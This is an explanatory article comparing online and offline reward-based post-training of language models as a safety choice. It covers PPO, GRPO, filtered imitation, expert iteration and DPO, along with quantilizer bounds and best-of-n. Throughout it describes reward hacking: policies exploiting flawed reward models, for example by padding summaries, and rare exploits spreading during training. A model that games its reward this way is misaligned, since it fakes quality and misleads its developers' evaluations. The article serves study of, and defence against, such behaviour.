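# Offline versus online policy optimization as a safety design choice

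## What do online and offline mean when a language model is trained on a reward?

A large language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then adjust it in a stage called post-training. In much of this stage, the model produces responses, a grader gives each one a number (the reward), and an optimiser changes the model's weights to make high-reward responses more probable. In online training, the model keeps generating new responses while its weights change, and the grader scores them as they come. In offline training, all the updates use a dataset of responses generated and scored before training began.

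Engineers mostly choose between online and offline training based on cost and performance. The choice may also matter for safety, because graders make mistakes and training can amplify them. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues wrote in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) that online methods are prone to reward "hacking" and that methods that learn from a fixed dataset are less so. They added that data collected separately from training are easy to inspect for such problems. Both claims appear as background in the paper's introduction, and testing them requires carefully defining "online" and "offline".

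### A summariser with a flawed scorer

Suppose a company wants a model that summarises news articles. Given an article, the model assigns a probability to every possible summary. Researchers call this kind of probability distribution over responses to a prompt a policy. The true reward is the quality the company wants, in this case how useful a summary is to a reader in a hurry. No program can compute that, so training uses a proxy reward, a number from a grader that should track the true reward. In mathematics or programming, the grader can be a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. For summaries, it is usually a reward model, a second language model adapted to output a single number.

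*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard way to build a reward model. The starting policy produces two summaries of the same article, and a person picks the better one. If the reward model gives summaries a and b the scores r(a) and r(b), it predicts that a person will prefer a with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts r until these predictions fit many recorded choices.

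A reward model can learn a flaw even when nobody has been careless. Among ordinary summaries, the longer ones tend to be more complete, so people tend to pick them, and the reward model learns to give longer summaries higher scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, where a reward model learns that longer answers are always better, and the rule fails once answers grow beyond the lengths in its training data. They had also seen optimised policies produce very long answers when a short one would have been better. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that reward scores rose with length, and that PPO, the online algorithm described below, clearly lengthened outputs across the settings it studied.

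Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward by a route the designers did not intend, as when a summariser pads its text to collect higher scores. Over-optimisation is the pattern this can produce in the measurements, where further training raises the proxy reward, or improves the fit to the scored data, while the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimisation in nearly these terms, though like many papers it also uses "reward hacking" for the same thing. A frozen reward is a proxy reward that nobody updates while the policy changes, so any flaw it has at the start remains exploitable throughout training.

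One more quantity appears in almost every experiment. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the trained policy π has moved from its starting point π₀. To compute it, take responses from the trained policy and average log[π(y) / π₀(y)] over them, where y is a response. The unit is the nat. If every summary that the trained policy produces is 20 times as probable under π as it was under π₀, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats. Many training runs subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the optimiser maximises

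average proxy reward − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β holds the policy closer to its start.

### Four procedures

Suppose an article has four summaries, of 40, 60, 90 and 150 words, and the reward model scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. Readers would choose the 90-word summary, but the 150-word one gets the highest score. The four procedures below can all learn from these scores, and each will learn something wrong as a result.

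**PPO-style training.** PPO stands for proximal policy optimisation. Its now common relative GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) works as follows.

1. The current policy generates a group of summaries for each article in a small batch.
2. The reward model scores them at once.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score, 0.5 in the example, from each score. The four summaries get −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the scores.)
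4. The optimiser changes the weights, making summaries with positive values more probable and those with negative values less probable. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to change any word's probability by more than a set ratio on one batch.
5. The updated policy generates the next batch.

The model also learns from low-scored samples, because the update makes them less likely. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a 300-step GRPO run in which the newest policy generated 8 responses to each of 8 prompts at every step. If all the responses in a group have the same score, the model learns nothing from that group, because each score minus the group average is zero. Standard PPO estimates the expected score with an additional network instead of a group average.

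**Filtered imitation**, also called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, does its sampling and scoring in one go.

1. The starting policy generates many summaries of every article.
2. The reward model scores all of them, once.
3. The developers keep the best summary for each article, or every summary above a threshold, and throw the rest away.
4. The optimiser trains the policy to reproduce the kept summaries by ordinary next-word prediction, often in several passes.

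If the developers in the example keep one summary per article, they train the policy only on the 150-word one, so it never learns that the 40-word summary scored badly. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) similarly notes that filtered imitation discards failed samples, whereas GRPO down-weights them. Filtering can discard a large share of the samples. Chaudhry drew 192 responses for each of 100 prompts of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all, and trained on the 7,961 that remained after removing incorrect responses and duplicates.

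**Expert iteration** repeats filtered imitation in rounds.

1. The policy goes through one round of filtered imitation.
2. The newly trained policy generates a fresh set of summaries.
3. The same reward model scores them, and the developers filter again.
4. The optimiser trains on the new selection, and the next round begins.

The weights change many times within a round while the dataset stays fixed. Each round discards low-scored samples. Chaudhry's version ran three rounds, so it refreshed the sampling policy three times, compared with 300 times for GRPO.

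**A direct preference method on fixed pairs** needs no separate reward model during training. The best known is DPO (direct preference optimisation).

1. Somebody assembles pairs of summaries of the same article. They may come from the starting policy, an older model or a different model altogether.
2. People, or a reward model, mark the better summary in each pair before training starts.
3. The optimiser goes through the pairs and changes the weights so that the preferred summary gains probability relative to the rejected one. The policy generates nothing.

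Training still uses the low-scored summary as the rejected half of its pair. The label marks the 150-word summary as better and the 40-word one as worse, so it encodes a preference for length.

The mathematics behind DPO explains why the reward model can disappear. As Rafailov and colleagues recount, the policy that best satisfies the penalised objective above has a known form: it multiplies each summary's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Turned round, this gives the reward as r = β log(π/π₀) plus a constant that is the same for all summaries of one article. Only differences between rewards enter the preference formula, so the constant cancels. For a preferred summary a and a rejected summary b, the loss to minimise becomes

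−log σ( β log[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β log[π(b)/π₀(b)] ).

The policy therefore also serves as an implicit reward model. IPO, another method in this family, replaces the logistic loss with a squared loss that pushes the margin between the two summaries toward a fixed value.

### Three things that "offline" runs together

Data staleness is the age of the training samples, measured by the number of policy updates since they were generated. Learning is on-policy if the current policy generated the samples and off-policy if an older or different one did. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats staleness as adjustable by changing how often the trained weights are copied into the sampling model. The number of updates between copies is s. Fully online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and many schedules lie between, including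 asynchronous ones, where sampling and training overlap.

Evaluator staleness is the distance between the policy's current outputs and the outputs in the reward model's training data. Sampling new outputs from the policy does not reduce it. For example, if a summariser has drifted to writing 400-word texts, a reward model trained on judgements of 100-word texts has to score them, however fresh the samples are. Retraining the reward model on new judgements can reduce staleness, but that is a separate decision from how often to resample. A test suite has no training data, so it cannot become stale in this sense, although a policy can still produce programs that the test writers did not anticipate.

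Training methods also differ in whether they score the policy's new outputs. Suppose that after 200 updates the summariser begins to repeat its opening sentence at the end. In PPO-style training, the reward model scores summaries with this repetition, and a high score makes the next update reinforce it. Filtered imitation doesn't score the repetition, so it can grow only if imitating the kept summaries happens to produce it.

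| Procedure | Age of the samples | Age of the evaluator, if frozen | Can the policy trigger new scoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-style training | At most a few updates | Grows as the policy moves; it scores every new batch | Yes, at every step |
| Filtered imitation | Grows until training ends | Scores only the starting policy's outputs | No |
| Expert iteration | Grows within a round, resets at the next | Grows from round to round | Yes, once per round |
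| Direct preference method, fixed pairs | Old from the start, and grows | Labels fixed before training | No |

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) saved every sample from an online run, then trained a second copy of the starting policy on those samples in the original order. The second run made the same updates as the first, apart from numerical noise in the hardware. It was offline by any ordinary definition, since its dataset was complete before it began. But any reward hacking in the first run would reappear in the second, because the scores had already influenced what the first policy generated next. A fixed dataset can protect against that feedback only if the data was generated without it.

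The literature uses "online" and "offline" inconsistently. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) classes filtered imitation as offline reinforcement learning even when it runs in repeated cycles, while *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) calls the samples in its own repeated cycle online. Gao and colleagues use "online" for periodically training a new reward model on fresh human feedback, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise reserves the word for training that can collect new preference data. By that definition, PPO against a frozen reward model is offline, although elsewhere it is the standard example of online training.

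### Where the procedures came from, and who uses them

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they trained a program to play Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. A slow tree search, the expert, worked out strong moves, and a fast neural network, the apprentice, learned to imitate them. The improved network then guided the search, which made the expert stronger for the next round.

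Language-model versions of expert iteration replace the search with sampling and a filter. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) credited expert iteration as the inspiration for *STaR*. They had a model write out its reasoning on each problem, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. When the model got a problem wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They noted that the filter resembles a policy gradient, the kind of update PPO makes, in which failed samples contribute nothing. Gulcehre and colleagues observed that part of ReST's update also looks like an online policy gradient at the start of training, when the policy still matches the one that generated the data. The resemblance fades as the policy changes.

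RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, used learned reward models to select training samples. In RAFT, Dong and colleagues sampled K responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest reward and fine-tuned on it. ReST alternates a "Grow" step, which generates a dataset, with several "Improve" steps, which train on it under a rising score threshold. Reducing computing requirements was a large part of the motive. Dong and colleagues note that PPO typically holds four models in memory at once, while RAFT can load one at a time. They also claimed a safety benefit, that watching the selected samples helps to mitigate reward hacking. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, then described these methods in a single mathematical framework. They differ from standard reinforcement learning, in this account, in how they sample, since the method in the paper draws its data from a policy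 held fixed since the previous round. Like STaR, that method restarts from the original model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the latest one.

Accounts from 2025 and 2026 suggest that all four procedures are still in use. Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, call DPO and GRPO the "gold standard" for alignment fine-tuning and describe GRPO as widely used for models that reason before they answer. Chaudhry, writing in October 2026, treats reinforcement learning with automatic answer checking, most often through GRPO, as a standard way to improve reasoning. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as commonly used in post-training. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, finds that recent systems increasingly chain offline supervision, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning in one pipeline. These researchers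 describe general practice and don't report the proportions in which any particular laboratory used these methods for its current model.

### A large reward model in place of human judgement

Measuring over-optimisation requires the true reward, and asking people to judge thousands of responses at every stage of training is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using the scores of one large reward model, the "gold" model, as the true reward, a method many later experiments copy. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised against a frozen proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimiser never used. The gold score rose and then fell as the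 KL divergence grew.

Tang and colleagues adapted the design to compare online with offline training. They used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to relabel existing preference datasets. For online training, they trained a proxy preference model on the relabelled pairs, then used it to judge fresh samples from the policy. For offline training, they trained the policy directly on the same pairs. Both methods used the IPO loss, so they differed mainly in the source of the responses. To evaluate each trained policy, the researchers used the gold model to compare its responses with those of a fixed rival on 2,048 prompts and counted the wins.

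Researchers still use this method. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 labelled comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues used a looser version, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. GPT-4 was not the source of the preferences in the training data, so less favourable verdicts from it could partly reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and that source.

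If the gold model also overrates long texts, the summariser's padding will register as a genuine improvement and the experiment won't detect the hack. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, and that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They also warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimisation methods, since a policy can move a long way without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, or change its behaviour greatly within a small KL budget. Tang and colleagues nevertheless plot online and offline training against a shared KL budget. Their curves show what each method achieves at a given distance from the starting policy, but not how strongly it has optimised the proxy.

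## Why might a fixed dataset make a flawed reward harder to exploit?

A policy that learns by imitation should mostly behave like its training data. If the data contain little reward hacking, the policy should hack little too, even if the scores used to select the data were flawed. Sam Marks (2022) used this idea in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* and extended it to policies that go on to imitate their own best samples. Marks expected bad behaviour to spread slowly in such policies, which would give people time to notice and stop it.

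### How fast a hack spreads by imitation

Marks was writing about the decision transformer, a model that learns to predict sequences of game states, actions and rewards much as a language model predicts words. It trains on recorded games, typically played by people. To get good play, the user asks it to continue a game that ends in a high score. In the online version, the model then plays its own games and trains on those too. Marks preferred to ask for a percentile of past scores, such as the 95th, so that the target rises as play improves. This is close to expert iteration, since the policy repeatedly imitates its own highest-scoring games.

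In the offline stage, the model cannot do damage by experimenting, because it does not act. Human data also reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If the human players never knock over a vase, a model that imitates them seldom will, even if knocking one over doesn't affect the score. The online stage puts these advantages at risk, but Marks defended it with an example. Suppose the model keeps its last 10,000 episodes and imitates the top 5%, or 500 episodes, one of which is a reward hack with an enormous score. A policy that hacked every time would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should raise the hack's probability only slightly.

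An imitator gives the hack the same weight as any other kept sample, so the size of the hack's score makes no difference in this example. In PPO-style training, it matters a great deal. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt, and seven score 100 while the hack scores 10,000. The average is 1,337.5, so the hack's advantage is +8,662.5 and each ordinary response's is −1,237.5. (Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about +2.6 and −0.4.) Clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy toward the hack, but the next batch can move it further in the same direction.

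The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected in the comments that a capable model could switch strategy after a single example. After seeing a score of 10,000, it may revise its estimate of what counts as a high score and aim for the new figure. Marks replied that the algorithm calculates the target from the stored episodes, not from the model's own estimate. The model also learns to imitate past episodes with that score rather than to do whatever would achieve it. Part of Gwern's objection does not apply to filtered imitation, where the policy never sees a score. The rest depends on how far a large network generalises from one example, which the training objective alone does not determine.

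Marks's post proposes two experiments and gives no results for either. The first would repeat earlier work on summarisation, in which optimising against a frozen reward model produced summaries that people did not like. It would compare an online imitator with other reinforcement learning methods and with training under a KL penalty, and record how quickly and decisively over-optimisation appeared in each. The second would use a simulated agent that should water tomatoes but can collect reward by putting a bucket on its head. It would test whether the agent at first wears the bucket for parts of a few episodes or soon wears it throughout nearly all of them.

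Marks called parts of the case "suggestive argument sketches" and listed several ways it could fail. Unfamiliar inputs may lead to unfamiliar outputs. Hacking may differ only slightly from ordinary behaviour, in which case it could appear suddenly. After enough online training, hacking could itself become normal in the data. As one remedy, Marks suggested drawing a fixed share of the data, perhaps half, from the original human episodes throughout training. A model could also imitate good behaviour while having different goals from its designers.

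Tomek Korbak, now a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, pointed out that a policy cannot improve just by imitating its own samples. If it imitates all of them, without a filter, the average update is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = 0,

because the probabilities of all responses y always add up to 1. Improvement needs access to the reward, and Marks agreed that the online stage has it. It follows that whatever makes the policy better at the task also passes on the reward's flaws. Slow imitation leaves time to intervene, but somebody still has to look at the samples and recognise the hack.

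### A grader with time to think

Offline training also makes the grader's task easier. All the responses exist before the first update, so a grader can spend minutes on each one, and people can settle the doubtful cases. The grader only has to score this fixed set accurately. An online grader must usually return its scores before the next update, without human help. It must also accurately score whatever the policy produces, including responses that have become common because the grader overrates them.

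Offline and online training can require the same amount of grading. Chaudhry's GRPO and filtered-imitation runs each drew 19,200 responses, which would take one person 320 hours to grade at one minute per response. For the fixed set, a team could divide the hours and finish before training began. The online run would need 300 pauses of about an hour each, and grading mistakes in one batch would affect the policy's responses in the next. If a grader wrongly rewards a trick that appears in one response in 1,000, the fixed set will contain about 19 cases. In the online run, the number can keep growing because each reward makes the trick more common.

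Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, saw this kind of growth when they trained models online for clinical counselling and creative writing. With the reward model as the only grader, its score kept rising, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns the reward model favoured spread to most responses, and even to the trained model's written reasoning, which the reward model did not explicitly score. The researchers then added a slower review by a language model, which periodically read recent samples without holding up training and wrote penalties for the undesirable patterns it found. A judge applied these penalties to every new sample. This allowed longer training and gave better results on later tests, so an online grader can get some of the careful review that a fixed dataset allows.

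A fixed dataset also postpones part of the problem, because no one scores the trained policy's new outputs until the policy is tested or deployed. Users may then encounter a shift in the distribution of outputs that the grader never faced.

### How much can one round of filtering amplify an exploit?

A simple bound from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers makes the safety argument for filtered imitation more precise. Taylor proposed the quantilizer as an alternative to systems that always take the highest-scoring action. As the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by their estimated value and picks at random from the top fraction q. One round of filtered imitation does roughly this, with the starting policy as the trusted distribution and the proxy reward as the estimated value.

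Let π₀(y) be the starting probability of a response y. The filter keeps the top fraction q of the probability and discards the rest. The kept probabilities add up to q, so dividing each of them by q makes them add up to 1 again. After exact imitation, a kept response has probability π₀(y)/q and a discarded one has probability zero. Therefore

π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every response y.

With q = 0.1, training makes no response more than ten times as likely, however high its score. If the harm a response does is measured by a number that is never negative, the average harm after training is at most 1/q times the average before, because every term in the average grows by at most that factor. This bound holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is or which responses cause it.

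Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. It can return y only if y is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times π₀(y). Returning the best of ten samples can therefore make y at most ten times as likely as it is under π₀, which is the same cap as keeping the top tenth.

*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) gives a reason to use a quantilizer. Suppose the designers know only that the proxy reward overrates the starting policy's responses by a small amount on average. A response with a one-in-a-million probability could still be scored 100,000 points too high, because that would add only 0.1 to the average error. An optimiser seeking the highest score would probably find it. Taylor proves that a quantilizer gives the best result when the true reward is as unfavourable as this knowledge allows.

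Training with a KL penalty has no such cap, because the factor exp(r/β) in its optimum grows without limit as the score r rises. Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of one in a million and scores 14β higher than every other response. Since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million, the exploit ends up with more than half of the total probability. DPO's loss derives from the same optimum, so training on fixed pairs does not by itself impose the cap. The cap comes from keeping only a fraction of the samples and weighting them equally.

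### An exploit with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a trick makes the reward model give any summary the top score, and the starting summariser uses it once in a million summaries. The developers draw 100,000 summaries from this summariser, keep the 10,000 highest-scoring ones and train the policy to imitate them exactly. The fraction kept is q = 0.1, so the expected probability of the trick after training is at most one in 100,000.

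Individual runs vary widely around that average. The chance that 100,000 samples contain the trick at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of runs, an exact imitator never learns it. If the trick appears once, the filter keeps it, and it makes up one in 10,000 of the kept samples. The trick is then 100 times as likely as it was at the start. This is ten times the bound on the trained policy, which holds only on average over possible datasets.

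A larger dataset makes the result steadier but no safer on average. Ten million samples would contain the trick about ten times, and if all ten copies were among the million kept samples, their share would again be one in 100,000. With only 1,000 samples, the trick would almost never appear, but a single copy would make up 1% of the 100 kept summaries. Developers searching the kept data by hand would have a fair chance of finding that copy among 100 summaries, but very little chance of finding any of the ten among a million.

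### What the bound leaves out

The bound does little to prevent exploits that are already common. If 10% of the starting policy's summaries contain padding and the reward model ranks all of them highest, the top tenth consists entirely of padded summaries. The bound allows this, since ten times 10% is 100%. The length bias in the first section's example is probably one of these common exploits, because ordinary policies already vary in how much they write.

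This cap also covers only one round. A second round against the same frozen reward can multiply the probability by up to 1/q again. The caps also multiply when a system filters individual actions rather than whole episodes. At q = 0.1, ten successive actions have a combined cap of ten billion. MIRI reports Taylor's own finding that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

The harm must also never be negative, so that hidden benefits can't offset it. Suppose half of the starting policy's summaries are short and one point better than their scores, while the other half are padded and one point worse. The scores are right on average. If the filter keeps the top-scoring half and those summaries are the padded ones, the average error rises from zero to one point. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that, in general, the guarantee holds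 only if there is a limit on how far the proxy can underrate a response.

The proof assumes exact imitation, which real training does not achieve. Carey notes that a practical quantilizer has access only to samples from the starting distribution and only approximates the filtered one. A network can also generalise in ways that the kept samples do not determine. If all the kept summaries of short articles are rather long, the policy's summary of a 30-page report could still be long or short, and the bound does not apply to cases outside the data.

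Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to move forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. In another, a pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In the third, a car had to reach a finish line but was rewarded for being far to the right. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the flawed reward in all three. The hopper, for example, trained with PPO, learned to lean over and fall. Policies that imitated the top-scoring human demonstrations got a better true reward than the reinforcement learning agents on every task.

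The same policies compared less favorably with imitation of all the demonstrations. Keeping only the top 1% substantially improved results for the hopper, but the filtered imitators did somewhat worse than the unfiltered one on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. Much of the protection therefore seems to have come from the human demonstrations, which the reinforcement learning agents did not have, and less from the filter.

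*Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers from language models, derives the discouraging result that keeping a smaller fraction of samples makes the result more capable than the starting policy but also weakens the guarantee. Stronger selection also requires more samples. A filter with q = 0.1 provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of selection and needs ten samples for each one it keeps, while 10 bits would need about 1,000. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than stronger optimisers, but need not be safer than the model they sample from.

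### Errors that a fixed dataset never corrects

Research on offline reinforcement learning for robots and games gives a reason to expect the opposite of Marks's prediction. Many algorithms in this field learn a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. They update it toward

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action that the current policy would take there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. The dataset may contain no example of a′ in that situation, so its value is a guess. The policy chooses actions with high estimated values, which favours guesses that are too high, and the update then copies the error into the values of earlier actions.

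Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on the hopping robot with three fixed datasets: varied exploration, expert performance, and the stream of data that another DDPG agent was collecting as it learned. In every case, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. The third result was the most surprising, because both agents used the same algorithm and learned from the same data. They differed because only the agent collecting the data could test its overestimates by acting on them.

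*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes how these errors build up. An online agent can try an action it overrates and see that the result is worse than expected, but an offline agent cannot, so each round of updates builds on the errors of the last. In one experiment the paper reproduces, the agent's actual return rose and then fell sharply as training continued, and larger datasets did not generally prevent the decline. The curve looks like over-optimisation against a flawed reward, but the recorded rewards were correct and the policy was exploiting errors in its own value estimates.

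This objection applies only in part to a language model with a flawed reward. Online sampling corrects errors in what a policy has learned about the reward it is training on. This helps if the reward is right. But if a reward model overrates 400-word summaries, one sampled online gets a high score, and the policy learns to exploit the flaw more accurately.

The risk applies to offline methods that base updates on estimated values of actions missing from the data, mainly Q-learning and actor-critic methods such as DDPG. Filtered imitation makes no such estimates. DPO and IPO do not build one estimate on another, but they can still raise the probability of responses that nobody scored, because they assign an implicit reward to every possible response and train only on the recorded pairs. A later section covers measurements of this effect.

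Imitation has a related weakness in long tasks. Levine and colleagues give worst-case bounds for a policy that imitates correct actions with error rate ε over H steps. If the policy learns only from situations that someone else reached, the expected number of mistakes can grow as H²ε, because one mistake leads to unfamiliar situations and further mistakes. If an expert also labels the situations that the policy itself reaches, the number grows at most as Hε. For ε = 0.1% and H = 100, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes, leaving out a constant factor. The safety argument relies on the policy behaving like its data, which a policy that has drifted this far no longer does.

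The usual remedy is to keep the policy near the data. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model to propose actions like those in the dataset and chose the proposal with the highest estimated value, much like best-of-n sampling from an imitator. On Atari games, *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that the existing algorithms did worse than both an online learner and the policy that collected the data. A version of Fujimoto's method adapted for games outperformed the earlier algorithms.

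Staying close to the data can make up for a wrong reward. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. Offline algorithms that penalise leaving the data often learned good and safe behaviour anyway, because recordings typically stopped when the agent failed, so a policy that tried to stay within the recorded situations had to avoid failing. Li and colleagues warn that data with the opposite bias would lead to bad behaviour even with the right reward, and that broader data can make a policy more sensitive to reward errors. A summariser's samples have no similar bias toward good summaries unless its developers add one.

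The protection may also end when online training follows. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three values of β, then trained each version online against a set of reward models. Cumulative reward hacking, by their measure, rose with β from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, so it was highest for the version that DPO had kept closest to the starting model. This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six and β also set the strength of the penalty in the online stage. The paper's proposed explanation is that cautious offline training narrows the range of a model's responses, but the three versions had almost the same entropy, the paper's measure of that range, before online training began.

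## Does picking the best of n samples exploit a frozen reward model less than PPO does?

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, without any training. One round of filtered imitation selects its training data in much the same way, so the selected responses show what the policy will learn to imitate. PPO repeatedly updates the policy to score higher on the same reward model. In 2022, Gao and colleagues tested both methods on the same frozen proxy reward models, and their experiment is still the main direct comparison.

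### The 2022 measurement

The policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations. The gold model and the proxies were the ones described in the first section. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment that varied it. The researchers fitted the average gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence:

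- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- PPO: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. Roughly, α sets how much the policy gains at first and β how fast the proxy's errors cancel the gain. The researchers chose these forms because they fitted well and did not derive them from theory. The PPO law has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the starting point.

Relative to where it peaks, the best-of-n curve falls back to zero sooner than the PPO curve. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and reaches zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The PPO curve reaches zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

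For best-of-n, a formula gives the KL divergence directly. Let u be the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. A single random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between u = 0 and u = 1, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected responses gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. It assumes that no two responses tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. For example, if a policy has only two possible answers and they are equally likely, best-of-n can move it by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Long responses rarely repeat, so the formula should be close for them.

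Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n law when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the law predicted the new results well. The PPO law had an easier test because they had already seen the later part of each run when they chose its form, although they fitted its coefficients to the early part and extrapolated to the rest.

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. As proxy size increased, β fell smoothly for both best-of-n and PPO, while a single α fitted all the PPO runs. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

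These curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and scored 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge answer.

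### Equal KL divergence or equal proxy reward

PPO needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve by the same amount and to begin over-optimising. Gao and colleagues' warning about KL divergence applies here, so this difference does not by itself show that PPO exploits the reward model less.

A policy's KL divergence can grow without changing either the reward model's score or the true reward. Suppose a summariser chooses evenly between two synonyms at ten places in each summary, and after training it always picks the first. That adds 10 × log 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,000 uses. PPO has many opportunities to drift like this because each update starts from the last policy. Without a penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-n always samples from the starting policy, and its KL divergence grows only with log n. *Optimizing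 the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes a similar point about comparing training, selection and prompt revision. It argues that a large shift may lead to outputs the evaluator scores accurately, while a small one may concentrate probability on an exploit close to the start.

Later work also suggests that some of PPO's KL divergence comes from changes that don't increase reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites evidence that best-of-n often achieves a better win rate for its KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and theory that best-of-n approaches, in the limit, the ideal solution of KL-constrained reinforcement learning. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with an approximation of that solution, made by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses per prompt according to their proxy scores. The peak gold reward depended on the amount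 of preference data in almost the same way for both. If best-of-n and ideal reinforcement learning are this similar, much of the difference between best-of-n and PPO at equal KL divergence in the 2022 results probably came from the path PPO takes.

The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. PPO started with a larger gap between the two rewards, so under light optimisation best-of-n gained more gold reward for each point of proxy reward. PPO went on to reach a higher peak in gold reward, so it gave the better policy when stopped at the ideal point. Neither result shows that best-of-n generally exploits the reward model less.

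Best-of-n is limited in practice by the number of samples it needs. Suppose the gold reward peaks at n = 100, or 3.6 nats. If the fitted law held that far, the gold reward would return to its starting level at about 14.5 nats, which would take around 5 million samples per prompt. PPO can keep moving away from the initial policy by running for longer.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) repeated the experiment with open models, and its results give some evidence that over-optimisation is harder to prevent in PPO than in best-of-n. The paper replaced the single proxy with several reward models and tested two conservative ways of combining their scores, one of which takes the lowest score. With either method, best-of-n showed no visible over-optimisation at up to 12,500 samples. Both methods reduced over-optimisation in PPO, but eliminating it also required a small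 KL penalty.

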